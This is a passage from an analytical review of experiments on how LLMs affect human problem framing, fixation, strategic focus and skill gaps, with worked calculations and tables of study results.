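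People can fixate on their own first idea just as they can on an example. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite research in which people stuck to their own ideas more than to examples they had seen. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes a well-known chess experiment in which strong players could win by either a familiar five-move sequence or a less familiar three-move one. Most played the familiar sequence and missed the shorter one. Players in such experiments often believe they are still looking for something better.

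This problem is less serious for a list of objectives than for a diagnosis. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to choose between two answers, but the elevator owner can add the AI's objectives to her own without giving any up, so a poor first list does her little harm. If she has to settle on a single frame, such as speed or boredom, her situation is more like the radiologist's, and writing her frame down first might make her defend it.

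### What separate lists could gain

A simple calculation shows how much the order could matter. Suppose a person working alone omits 56% of her relevant objectives, as the students in the first business school study did, and an AI list omits 50%. The second figure is an assumption, since no study has measured it for personal decisions. Suppose also that she recognises and keeps every relevant objective she sees, and that the AI's omissions are independent of hers. If they make their lists separately and she merges them, the merged list omits only the objectives both missed, which is 0.56 × 0.50 = 28%. If she starts from the AI's list and adds nothing, she omits 50%.

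Adding nothing is the extreme case. If she finds a share q of the objectives that the AI missed, the share she omits overall is 0.50 × (1 − q).

| Way of working | Relevant objectives omitted |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 56% |
| AI list, person adds nothing | 50% |
| AI list, person finds 22% of what it lacks | 39% |
| AI list, person finds 44% of what it lacks | 28% |
| Separate lists, merged | 28% |

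The fourth row is as good as the fifth. If reading the AI's list did not affect her own search, she would find 44% of the missing objectives, the same share as on a blank page, and the order would make no difference. Separate lists are better only to the extent that the AI's list reduces her own search, through fixation or because the task already looks finished. The nearest evidence is Bond and colleagues' experiment with printed sample objectives, which suggests some reduction, though its size is uncertain.

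The assumption of independence matters even more. If the AI named nearly everything she forgot, the merged list would omit only 6%. If her objectives were all on the AI's list, she would gain nothing from merging and would still omit 50%. The second case is probably closer to the truth for a routine decision, because both she and the AI will think of the obvious objectives. She gains most from merging when she knows things about her situation that an AI could not have learned from its training.

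She can also lose that independence by pasting her own list into the prompt. The people who copied words from the brief into Midjourney got images like the example, and an LLM given her list will probably extend it in the same direction. She can get a separate list by describing the decision without her objectives, though even the description will reflect some of her framing.

The difference grows when several people work on the same decision. Five people who each omit a random 56% would together omit only about 6% (0.56⁵ ≈ 0.055). This roughly matches the Swiss wastewater study, where five to nine people were enough for a full list. If all five start from the same AI list and add nothing, they still omit 50% together. An organisation that gives everyone the same AI draft before a meeting could therefore lose much of the benefit of involving several people, even if the draft is better than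 anything one of them would have written.

### From fixation on solutions to fixation on frames

Nearly all of this research is about solutions. Crilly and Coimbra Cardoso say that most studies of design fixation are studies of "ideation fixation", in which people generate ideas for a problem that someone else has set. They list fixation on the problem and on the goal as separate possibilities that need their own research. Participants in the avatar experiment, for instance, were assigned to design a character for a chatbot, so they had no reason to ask whether it needed one.

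Copying a solution can nevertheless keep a frame in place. If each of the elevator owner's plans includes a motor, she is still treating speed as the problem, so evidence that people repeat features is indirect evidence that they keep frames. Variety in solutions is weaker evidence that they change frames. A new motor, a better control algorithm and a second elevator shaft would count as three types of solution and give her a good score for variety, but all three treat speed as the problem. The participant who went from dragons to Einstein to an abstract design also produced very different ideas without changing the problem.

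The avatar study's most relevant finding for problem framing may be that so many of the prompts reused the client's wording. If the owner gives an LLM her tenants' complaint in their own words, her prompt will already frame the problem as one of speed before the LLM has suggested anything, and the first example she sees will assume that frame.

A direct test would have to record how people understand the problem as well as what they propose. Laakso, Björklund and Kirjavainen (2016), in *Collaborative Fixation in Early Problem Exploration and Ideation Workshops*, did this for student teams without AI, tracing how an early workshop influenced the way members represented the problem and their ideas for solving it. With AI, an experimenter could randomly assign people to see either a frame or a solution from an LLM, then ask them what the problem was. If people shown a new motor for a slow elevator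 described the problem as speed, and people shown mirrors described it as boredom, the examples would have changed how they framed the problem.

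## Experiments that put AI into the framing step

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, comes closest to such a test. In its randomised trial, 305 MBA students came up with strategic options for a company. Students with an LLM listed more options than students without one. Their options showed less "strategic focus" if they had also used the LLM to define the problem, but not if they had used it only after that step.

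People use AI to frame problems when they can choose. *How generative AI supports human in conceptual design* found that novice designers got help from AI mostly while defining the problem and generating ideas, and mostly selected and evaluated ideas themselves. *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026) observed pairs of software designers. Five pairs used an LLM to explore the problem, and three left an entire design decision to it.

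### Help before the problem is settled

*LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024) is the registered plan for what appears to be the same INSEAD trial. Each student reads a short case about a company whose profits are falling, writes down possible causes, lists the company's strategic options and picks the best one. A computer assigns the students to three groups balanced for gender and consulting experience. The first group works without an LLM, the second uses one to find the causes and develop the options, and the third finds the causes unaided and uses an LLM only for the options.

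The working paper's abstract does not define strategic focus. The closest measure in the registration is the number or share of a student's options that two coders, who don't know the student's group, judge to be strategic rather than operational. Leaving a market would presumably count as strategic, and renegotiating a supplier's contract as operational.

It matters whether strategic focus is measured by the number of strategic options or by their share of the list. Suppose a student working alone would list four options, three of them strategic, but with an LLM would list eight, four of them strategic. With the LLM, her share of strategic options falls from 75% to 50%, even though she lists one more of them. If she then picks the best option on her list, the extra operational ones do her little harm. This dilution can't easily explain the whole result, because the students who used the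 LLM only for options also listed more of them and kept their focus. But the abstract gives only the direction of the effects, not their size, so the two LLM groups may have added different numbers of options.

Losing strategic focus also doesn't necessarily make a decision worse. A company with falling profits may need a cheaper supplier more than a new market. The trial is good evidence that using an LLM to formulate the problem changes the kind of options people then consider, but much weaker evidence that the change is for the worse.

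To explain the result, the researchers propose that students anchor on the LLM's account of the problem and then search for options close to it. They inferred this from the result, and the trial did not test it, because it randomised when students could use the LLM but not what the LLM told them about the problem.

The content of the LLM's answers could produce the same result without any anchoring. An LLM asked to explain falling profits may list ordinary causes such as high costs and poor stock control. A student who writes one remedy for each cause will then produce mostly operational options, as she would if the causes came from a textbook. Similarly, if the elevator owner asks why her tenants are complaining and gets a list of ten mechanical faults, she may just write a repair for each.

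The amount of AI use could also explain the result. In the registered design, the students who used the LLM for the causes also used it for the options, so they used it for two tasks, while the last group used it for only one. A fourth group that used an LLM only for the causes would have separated the effect of early use from that of more use. To test anchoring, an experimenter could give some students an LLM's list of strategic causes and others its list of operational causes, then check whether each group's options follow its list.

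Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Late to Prune* that teams did better when they had AI early, which seems to conflict with the INSEAD result. They gave 148 teams of three 40 minutes to design a product, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to review the result. Some teams had an LLM during the search, and others had it only during the selection. Expert raters scored the early teams' proposals 0.62 standard deviations higher for creativity. Late access brought no detectable gain over having no AI.

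Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to screening. Early teams had about 20 distinct ideas when they began to select, and they cut these to fewer than three proposals. Teams without AI had about four ideas at that point. Late teams had finished their search when they received the AI's ideas, and they often added those ideas without comparing them with anything. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals were no better.

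The two findings are compatible because "early" refers to a different stage in each. Huang and colleagues told every team what to design, so their early teams had AI at the start of the search for solutions. Both LLM groups at INSEAD had AI at that stage too. Students seem to have lost focus from using it one step sooner, while they were still deciding what was wrong with the company. Screening might also help at that step if people asked an LLM for several accounts of the problem and had to reject most of them, but neither experiment tested this.

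### Frames written with and without GPT-4o

Shin and colleagues measured the frames people produce, whereas the INSEAD trial measured the options people derive from a frame. In August 2024 they recruited 456 people with design experience through two crowdsourcing sites and gave each of them one of three everyday problems. In one, the staff of a growing office traditionally eat lunch together but can no longer agree on where to go. Participants had to write two novel and useful frames in Dorst's template. One frame that scored well for both novelty and usefulness treated the choice of restaurant as a game, in which employees earn points for joining outings and vote on the next place. A useful but less novel frame treated it as taking turns.

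Some participants had no AI, and others pressed a button that made GPT-4o produce finished frames. A third group used an interface in which GPT-4o worked through Dorst's nine steps and showed its results along the way, and a fourth chatted freely with ChatGPT. Fifteen designers who had done well on a quiz about reframing then rated each participant's favorite frame, without knowing how the participant had produced it.

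The frames were no more novel or useful with the LLM than without it, and the three ways of using it worked equally well. The LLM did not save much time either. People without it took 23 minutes on average, and the LLM groups took between 21 and 28. Going through Dorst's steps took the longest and brought no measurable improvement over getting a finished frame at once. However, GPT-4o did most of the intermediate work in that condition, so the steps may still help designers who carry them out themselves.

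People still found the LLM helpful. On a standard questionnaire about support for creative work, the three LLM groups gave it average scores of 61 to 65, within the range that the questionnaire's developers regard as good. But 93 of the 218 LLM users reported trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't novel. One said of the lunch problem, "It doesn't understand 'why' the lunchtime culture is important". Another, who had used the step-by-step version, said, "I didn't have to think very hard since the AI did everything". Such a user may find a tool helpful because it removes the work, whether or not it improves the frame.

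Shin and colleagues conclude that LLMs bring no benefit in problem reframing, but their data only rule out a large one. They compared 62 people without an LLM to 218 with one. By a standard approximation, a comparison of this size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation more than 90% of the time, but a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation less than 30% of the time. Each of the 15 judges also rated only 36 frames, so each frame received fewer than two ratings on average. This makes the scores noisier and real differences harder to detect.

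Another uncertainty is that the judges saw only the frame each participant had picked as best. If the LLM offered some excellent frames and people didn't pick them, the result would look the same as if it had offered none. Huang and colleagues' teams benefited from AI ideas partly because they discarded so many of them, but we don't know how well Shin's participants chose.

The researchers also removed 176 of their 456 recruits. Most of their reasons, such as failing an attention check or spending less than ten minutes on the task, applied to everyone. But they also dropped people who were given an LLM and didn't use it, a rule that couldn't apply to the group working alone. The people who ignored the LLM may have been unusually confident or unusually lazy. Removing them means that the groups no longer differed only by chance, and the bias could go in either direction. Analyzing everyone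 in their original group would have avoided this problem.

### Whether the LLM widened the gap between experts and novices

Shin and colleagues also report that LLMs widened the gap between designers who are good at reframing and those who are not. Among people who used an LLM, experts' frames were significantly more novel than novices' frames (by 12.54%, p = 0.01). Among people who worked alone, the difference was not significant. This result would matter a great deal for understanding who benefits from AI, but the evidence for it is weak.

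The study counted participants as "experts" if they correctly answered at least three of five multiple-choice questions about reframing. The researchers chose this cutoff because the number of participants fell sharply after two correct answers. The quiz tests knowledge of the theory, not skill at framing problems. About 76% of participants had more than three years of design experience, yet 72% counted as novices, so at least two thirds of the "novices" had that much experience.

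The groups were also very unequal in size:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 44 | 18 |
| Using an LLM | 157 | 61 |

The reported test statistic implies that the gap between experts and novices who used the LLM was about 0.4 standard deviations. If the gap were the same size among people who worked alone, a test with only 18 experts and 44 novices would find it significant about three times in ten. The lack of a significant gap in the first row would therefore be likely even if the LLM had no effect on the gap.

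Showing that the LLM widened the gap would require testing whether the gap in the second row is larger than the gap in the first, which is a test of the interaction between expertise and AI use. The paper reports no such test, and the sample was too small for one to be conclusive. Even if experts and novices were equally good without an LLM and differed by 0.4 standard deviations with one, the test would be significant only about one time in four.

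The wider gap between experts and novices could just as well come from novices doing worse as from experts doing better, since Shin and colleagues found no setting in which LLM users did significantly better than people working alone. The judges may also have contributed to the gap. They came from the same group of high scorers on the quiz as the experts, and might have preferred frames written by people who shared their idea of reframing. This would favour experts whether or not they had an LLM.

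It is still plausible that people who understand reframing are better at telling a new frame from a reworded one, and so get more out of an LLM. The experiment suggests this hypothesis but gives it little support.

### Broader lists and much the same predictions

A frame also includes what a person takes into account, and AI can change this a great deal without improving the decision. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with experience of business decisions watched pitch videos for two products on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter: a portable water filter, which later succeeded, and a charging and storage device for power sockets, which failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each as an investor would see them, then predicted which would do better. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per product.

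The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as costs, market size and value to the customer. Breadth is the number of categories a person covered, added up over the two products, so the maximum is 20. Depth is the average number of points per category.

| | No time limit, alone | No time limit, with LLM | Time limit, alone | Time limit, with LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
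| Depth | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Share of points about costs, competition, funding and similar matters | 17% | 42% | 13% | 30% |
| Picked the right product | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

When these people worked alone, they thought mostly about customers. The LLM added costs, competitors and funding to their lists, which resembles what a master list did for Bond and colleagues' business students. But the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give pros and cons under the same criteria they later used to count breadth, so anyone who copied its answer would have received a high score. The increase is therefore better evidence that the AI's considerations got onto people's lists than that people took them into account.

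Other results suggest that many LLM users did not fully take in the points in their lists. In an untimed memory test, they scored 1.57 for points from the AI and 1.68 for points they had written themselves, while people who had worked alone scored 1.90. LLM users also felt more overloaded with information and felt less ownership of their lists. Designers in Shin's experiment, by contrast, felt as much ownership with an LLM as without one. They had to choose a favourite frame and explain it, which may have made it feel more like their own.

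The differences in the last row of the table are not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the LLM was useless. Across both time conditions, 102 of 156 LLM users (65%) picked the right product, compared with 111 of 192 people working alone (58%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points worse with the LLM to 18 points better. Everyone also judged the same pair of products. A broader view might help with most investments but not with this one, so this experiment provides little evidence about the value of breadth. The researchers warn against treating their results as a negative verdict on LLMs.

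### Ready-made versions against questions

Shin and colleagues tested AI that supplies material for a frame, which most of their participants got by pressing a button. Xu and colleagues' experiment with the Five Whys suggested that people do more of the work when the AI asks questions rather than supplying material. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) scored the results of both kinds of help.

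Twenty graduate students in computing wrote mathematics problems about a given situation, such as nine friends who all shake hands at a party. This is a small, well-defined form of problem framing, because the student has to decide what to ask, which facts to include and what would count as an answer. GPT-4o responded to each draft with either two rewritten versions or two guiding questions, and the student then revised the draft. Each student wrote three problems with each kind of help. A researcher who didn't know which kind of help had been given scored the problems from 0 to 8 for correctness, clarity, difficulty and novelty.

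The average score rose from 2.13 to 4.08 with rewritten versions and from 2.00 to 2.72 with questions. Revision took about twice as long with questions. The advantage of rewritten versions over questions was most evident in clarity and novelty. One student found the rewritten versions "easier to act on" but said the questions "made me think more".

These scores measure assisted performance, and they are generous. A student who adopted a rewritten version got credit for GPT-4o's wording, and GPT-4o had just checked the draft against three of the four criteria the researcher would use. Sharmin and colleagues make the same point and do not claim that anyone learned more from either kind of help. They had no group that revised without AI, so a second look at the draft might account for much of the smaller gain. The longer revision time could reflect more thinking, but it could also mean that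 students were unsure what the questions meant.

A mathematics problem also has no client, and the students had no values at stake in the number of handshakes. If the elevator owner gets two rewritten versions of her complaint, she will probably end up with a clearer statement than if she gets two questions. This experiment was not designed to measure authorship, which includes whether the statement is the one she would have wanted.

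### A framework from City and two trials of newer models

Sabbah and Li, at City St George's, University of London, offer an untested theory of where in this process AI should help. They divide the work into problem discovery, in which people notice that something is wrong and gather information about it, and problem definition, in which people decide what the problem is. They expect LLMs to do well at discovery, which involves a lot of searching and summarising, and less well at definition, which requires people with different interests to interpret the situation and agree on a view of it. They illustrate the theory with cases, including a fictitious startup that can't keep up with its customers' feedback.

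Their framework gives both people and the LLM work at each step. Both search for signs of trouble. The LLM flags possible problems, and people decide which are worth solving. The LLM then suggests frames for people to rework. Finally, it plays the part of customers so that people can test their definition of the problem before they start on a solution.

The experiments fit the first part of this theory fairly well. LLMs lengthened people's lists of options and considerations, but in Shin's experiment they did not detectably improve people's frames. The theory predicts the INSEAD result less well. There, using an LLM during formulation seems to have changed the options people later considered.

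Simulated customers are the least convincing part. If the same model generates a frame and then simulates the customers, they may well share the frame's blind spots. If an LLM's frame for the elevator owner is that her tenants are bored, it will probably simulate bored tenants. Sabbah and Li accept that simulations do not replace feedback from real customers and recommend them as a quick, cheap approximation, but the owner could also talk to ten of her actual tenants quickly and cheaply.

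Two small studies used models newer than GPT-4o. In *Scenario to specification* (Ismatullaev and Kim, 2025), two teams of six people turned a story about a product's user into engineering specifications, the measurable requirements that the product has to meet. One team used OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before answering. That team wrote eight specifications in 10 minutes, while the team without AI wrote 17 in 14 minutes. The AI team's logs show that it had looked at more parts and technologies with the AI than it included in its design. Its members had too much information to deal with and had to check the AI's suggestions carefully, including one to use GPS indoors.

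The study had only one team in each condition, so any difference could be due to the people. For example, the unaided team had a mechanical engineer, while the AI team had a software engineer. A shorter list of specifications also may not be worse, and the AI team rated its own work as more user-centred (4.0 against 3.3 out of 5). The study is more useful for showing how AI suggestions can fail to reach the final specification than for estimating how often this happens.

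Rodenas and Rupprecht (2026), in *Human-AI Role Allocation in Design Thinking*, used ChatGPT 5.2, a much newer model. They had 33 working professionals, mostly in pairs, plan a product for a fictional company that sells indoor planting kits. At every stage, including defining the users' problem, some pairs started from the AI's proposal, revised it and let the AI write the final version. The others started with their own ideas, had the AI expand them and made the final decision themselves.

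People in the AI-first pairs rated the system easier to use, at 80 out of 100 compared with 71 in the other pairs. In their comments, they welcomed having less thinking and structuring to do, but some worried that the AI was dominating the process. People in the other pairs worried less about control and complained more about answers that were long, generic or too quick to agree with them. The workload scores are hard to interpret because people in the AI-first pairs scored higher, which the paper reports as a lighter load, but a higher score on this questionnaire normally means a heavier one.

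Nobody rated the frames, and the study reports no significance tests. In the AI-first pairs, the AI also finished each stage, so the design can't separate the effect of who framed the problem first from that of who finished. The study does suggest that handing over the first step still feels both easier and less comfortable with a GPT-5 series model.

### What results from GPT-4o can still show

Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, and the INSEAD trial, if it ran as registered in February 2024, used an even older model. Neither study of newer models measured the quality of frames, so the older results are still the best available, though some will remain valid for longer than others.

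Shin's finding that the LLM did not improve frames is probably the most likely to be out of date. Participants complained mainly that GPT-4o's frames were unoriginal or repetitive, which is a weakness of the model. A current model might well suggest better frames, which would help even people who accept the first one they see. Repeating the experiment with the same three problems would be cheap and would show how much has changed.

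A stronger model helps less when the difficulty is missing information. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, only four pairs told the LLM about constraints and decisions they had settled elsewhere. AI agents that can read the elevator owner's email and contracts may find some of this information, but they will not find objectives she never wrote down.

The results about how people treat AI material depend less on the model. GPT-4o users put considerations on their lists and then had trouble remembering them, and students with rewritten problems revised them quickly. Better output could make such behavior more common, because people would find less to object to.

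The INSEAD result could belong in either group. If students lost strategic focus because any ready-made account of a problem anchors their later search, a better model would anchor them too, though perhaps to a better account. If they lost it because an LLM from early 2024 listed mostly operational causes, a newer one might remove or even reverse the effect. Repeating the trial with a current model and recording the causes it suggests to each student would help distinguish these explanations.

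## How the user's skill and training change the result

How an LLM affects someone's frame may also depend on what that person can already do. Suppose the elevator owner is good at asking why a plan would work. An LLM might replace that skill by asking the question for her, so that skilled and unskilled owners end up with equally good frames. Or the LLM might complement her skill, if she applies it to the LLM's suggestions and gets more out of them than an unskilled owner would.

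Comparing skilled and unskilled users is a weak way to find out how skill changes the effect of AI assistance. Shin and colleagues reported a wider gap between experts and novices among people who had an LLM than among those who did not, but their experts probably differed from the novices in other ways too. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which participants are taught the skill.

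### A trial that assigned both the skill and the AI

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 1,053 first-year students at Bocconi University in Milan. In November 2025, each class got a short training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), both, or neither.

The training was a game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, name the mechanism behind each step, and say when the claim would fail. The untrained students answered the same questions without explanations or feedback. Everyone then wrote about 180 words of advice on how the university could get its alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise.

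Causal reasoning is only part of problem framing, and the students were given their goal. But causal reasoning is close to finding what Dorst calls a working principle. For example, a student who writes "sell pens" has proposed only a product, until they add a reason it would sell, such as that senior managers like to show where they studied.

Twenty master's students graded the answers from 1 to 5, with three graders for each answer. GPT-5 scored the causal reasoning, and automated text analysis counted the ideas and measured how different they were. The table compares each group with the students who had neither training nor ChatGPT. The last column is the sum of the paper's separate estimates.

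| Measure | Training only | ChatGPT only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming mechanisms (standard deviations) | +0.55 | −0.02 | +0.83 |
| Saying when a claim would fail (standard deviations) | +0.85 | +0.03 | +1.07 |
| Coherent logic (standard deviations) | +0.15 | +0.45 | +1.08 |
| Variety of ideas within an answer (standard deviations) | +0.55 | +0.12 | +0.65 |
| Difference from other students' ideas (standard deviations) | +0.47 | −0.05 | +0.47 |
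| Number of ideas | +0.3 | +2.3 | +3.3 |
| Graders' score (points) | −0.11 | +0.86 | +0.83 |

ChatGPT raised the graders' scores a great deal relative to the average of only 2.24 among students with neither treatment. It also gave students more ideas, but not more unusual ones. The training made ideas more unusual, and equally so with or without ChatGPT. Students with both named more mechanisms than those with the training alone, so on these measures AI complemented the skill.

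However, the trained students saw a reminder to use their new skills just before writing. The trial therefore shows that people can still use a skill when ChatGPT is available, but not that they would do so without a reminder or a month later. GPT-5 also checked for the same elements that the game had taught.

Some trained students may have asked ChatGPT to add mechanisms and conditions for failure. If so, they used the training to write a better prompt, and ChatGPT did the reasoning. *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the trial, states that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments". The paper is more cautious and notes that the trial's design does not trace how students arrived at their answers.

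### Why graders did not reward the trained students

The graders' rubric had two criteria, awareness and usage. An answer scored highly on awareness if it used many channels suited to alumni, such as LinkedIn groups and reunions, and had memorable features, such as limited editions. It scored highly on usage if it made buying easier and gave people reasons to buy, such as discounts. The rubric gave no points for explaining why a plan would work or when it would fail. With only about 180 words, a student who wrote a sentence about either probably had to leave out a channel or discount.

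Asirvatham and colleagues found that graders gave higher scores to coherent answers with many varied ideas. They gave lower scores to answers that named mechanisms or conditions for failure, and to ideas unlike those of other students. If these associations are causal, then by a rough calculation from the paper's estimates, the training lowered students' scores about 0.14 points by making their ideas more unusual, 0.10 by adding conditions for failure and 0.05 by adding mechanisms. It raised scores about 0.11 points by making the ideas within each answer more varied.

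In *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, the university's own account, Renda concludes that the evaluation was built around predefined answers. This describes the rubric fairly, but it doesn't show that the unusual ideas were good. Many ideas are unusual because they wouldn't work. The researchers also compared the answers with advice written by a marketing professor, the manager of the merchandise shop and an alumnus. ChatGPT made students' answers more like the experts' and the training did not, though this comparison also penalizes original ideas. To find out whether the rubric missed something valuable, the university would have to try some of the ideas and count the sales.

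The rubric also left out the client's fundamental objectives. Students read in the case that the merchandise was meant to strengthen the sense of belonging, promote the university's brand and make the institution look dynamic. Awareness and usage are means to these ends. If one student proposed a cheap badge that alumni would wear with pride, and another proposed a discount on hoodies that they would leave in a drawer, the hoodies could easily score higher. This was fair to the students, who had been told to aim for awareness and usage, but the scores measure how well they worked within a frame someone else had chosen.

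The rubric could easily include a line about conditions for failure, and students with both the training and ChatGPT would probably gain the most from it. Rewarding originality is harder, because a line that gave points for being different would reward bad ideas along with good ones. The rubric could instead have a line for each good idea, but its writer would need to have thought of them all, as with the mirrors in the elevator rubric.

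Graders also agreed with one another less about the trained students' answers than about those written with ChatGPT alone (intraclass correlation 0.32 against 0.53). Noisier scores make a real effect of training harder to detect. The small drop in the trained students' scores is uncertain too, because it is statistically significant only after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The trial included 1,053 students, but the researchers randomised them as 13 whole classes, which makes the results less precise than if they had randomised students individually. Three of the groups had three classes each, and the group with both treatments had four. Classmates share teachers and friends, so one unusual class could shift a group's average. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if the students came from about 50 independent groups, which probably makes the results look more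 certain than they are. One unusual class is unlikely to produce an effect of 0.85 standard deviations, but it could produce a small effect.

The trial also covered just one short task with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. Alfonso Gambardella, one of the Bocconi authors, told Renda that the study was "just one piece of a mosaic". Two authors work at OpenAI, another worked there while contributing to the study, and a fourth was a paid OpenAI contractor. OpenAI has an interest in the finding that ChatGPT improves students' work, though the researchers registered their plan before collecting the data.

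### Experienced managers and managers with doctorates

All the students at Bocconi were novices. Three researchers from the trial also took part in an experiment with managers, which Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Black Boxes*. The team built an AI system called Aristotle around the theory that a strategy is a causal claim about why a venture will create value. Managers are supposed to state, test and revise that claim.

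The full system has ten agents, each an LLM with its own role, and two of them help people formulate the problem. The experiment left out those two and used one agent that routes messages, one that proposes theories, and one that explains and coaches. The results are therefore about improving a plan after someone else has framed the problem.

In December 2024, 976 managers recruited online watched a three-minute video about the theory. Each then wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, and estimated its chance of success. They revised the plan and the estimate either alone, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with the three agents, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated the original and revised versions of every plan from 1 to 5, without knowing who had used AI.

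The table shows how much more each measure rose with AI than without it.

| Managers | Quality, GPT-4o | Quality, agents | Own estimate of success, GPT-4o | Own estimate of success, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (976) | +0.26 | −0.03 | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Ten or more years of managing (184) | +0.20 | +0.42 | +0.8 points | +4.0 points |
| With a PhD (113) | +0.55 | +0.16 | +4.7 points | +8.4 points |

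Ordinary GPT-4o improved managers' plans on average, while the specialised agents made managers more optimistic without improving their average plan. Experienced managers, however, did produce better plans with the agents. Managers with PhDs became much more optimistic, but the improvement in their plans was too small to distinguish from zero. Camuffo and colleagues call this an "expertise trap", in which sophisticated users gain confidence without finding better solutions.

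According to the paper's abstract, experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation", but their confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale when they used the agents, compared with 0.23 for managers overall. Some of that rise may have been justified, since their plans had improved. The confidence of managers with PhDs did not rise on the same scale, although their estimates of success did. They may also have gained the most from ordinary GPT-4o (+0.55, p = 0.10), so higher education doesn't seem to prevent people from benefiting from AI.

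It is also uncertain whether the agents helped experienced managers more than those with PhDs. The estimated effect was +0.42 for experienced managers, with a margin of error of about 0.4, and +0.16 for those with PhDs, with a margin of nearly 0.5, so the two effects could be equal. There is better evidence that the agents helped experienced managers more than less experienced ones. Because the overall average effect was close to zero, the agents must have lowered the quality of the 792 less experienced managers' plans by about 0.14. By a rough calculation, a gap this large between the two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance in a single planned comparison. But the researchers looked at several groups and outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

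The managers' messages may help explain why some gained more. Among managers with PhDs, 64% of those using the agents sent only one message, compared with 34% of those using GPT-4o. Experienced managers more often asked the agents to evaluate or refine their ideas. This fits the idea that skilled people benefit by working on the AI's answers. But managers chose how to use the system, and those who kept asking questions may have cared more about the task.

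### Whether AI levels differences in skill or widens them

The levelling hypothesis is that AI helps less skilled people more, so the gap between them and skilled people shrinks. The widening hypothesis is that skilled people get more out of AI, so the gap grows. Good evidence supports both, but it comes from different kinds of tasks.

Among experiments on whether AI narrows the gap between users, the closest to problem framing is *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,174 adults in Argentina answered an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to read a short report, work out what was wrong and propose a remedy. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

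Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree did better than those with less education by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.14. AI also brought the two groups almost level in finding the root cause of the problem. The less educated group with AI did much better than the more educated group without it. Few people reached the top score, so the limit on scores alone does not explain why the gap shrank.

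In this task, AI replaced much of the skill of diagnosing a problem. But the researchers had given each case a single root cause and written a report with everything needed to find it. They had also loaded the report into the assistant, so users didn't have to know what to tell it. Of those who used the assistant, 64% pasted its full text into their answers. More educated users gave more detailed instructions and were less likely to copy everything, which may explain why they kept a small lead. A larger gap reappeared when people answered questions without AI.

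Studies of real occupations have also often found that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment with management consultants in which AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. Weaker workers may also use AI more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, found a usage rate of 39% among the agents with the lowest customer ratings and 18% among those with the highest.

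The best evidence that AI assistance widens the gap between strong and weak performers comes from people running their own businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. About half got an assistant based on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp. The others got a business guide, which hardly any of them mentioned using. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. Businesses that were doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, and those that were doing badly did about 8% worse. (The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10%.) The loss for weak businesses and the difference in effect between weak and strong businesses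 were statistically significant, but the gain for strong businesses was less certain.

Strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, around two dozen suggestions each, but they used it differently. Weak entrepreneurs with the assistant were more likely than those without it to mention advertising or cutting prices, which can lose money if sales don't rise. Strong ones made more specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Otis and colleagues found this pattern by exploring the entrepreneurs' own descriptions of their changes, so it is a plausible but untested explanation of the results.

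Guy Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the levelling studies all give everyone the same task. Alex Imas argues in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that the levelling effect reverses when workers choose their own tasks. The Kenyan results suggest that choosing among answers matters at least as much, since the two groups asked such similar questions.

An example shows how the same difference in skill could lead to either result. Suppose a novice working alone finds a good frame 30% of the time and an expert 60%. An LLM then offers each a long list of frames. The novice picks one at random. The expert keeps all the good ones, rejects four out of five bad ones, and picks at random from those that remain.

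| | Novice picks a good frame | Expert picks a good frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| With an LLM, 90% of its frames are good | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| With an LLM, 25% of its frames are good | 25% | 63% | 38 points |

AI narrows the gap between expert and novice when nearly all its suggestions are good, because the expert has little to filter out. It widens the gap when most are bad, because the expert's filtering then matters a great deal. The novice in the last row even does worse than without AI, as the weak entrepreneurs did. The numbers are invented, and real novices don't pick entirely at random, but the example suggests that AI's effect on any framing task depends on how many of its suggestions would suit the person using it and how well she can tell which ones do.

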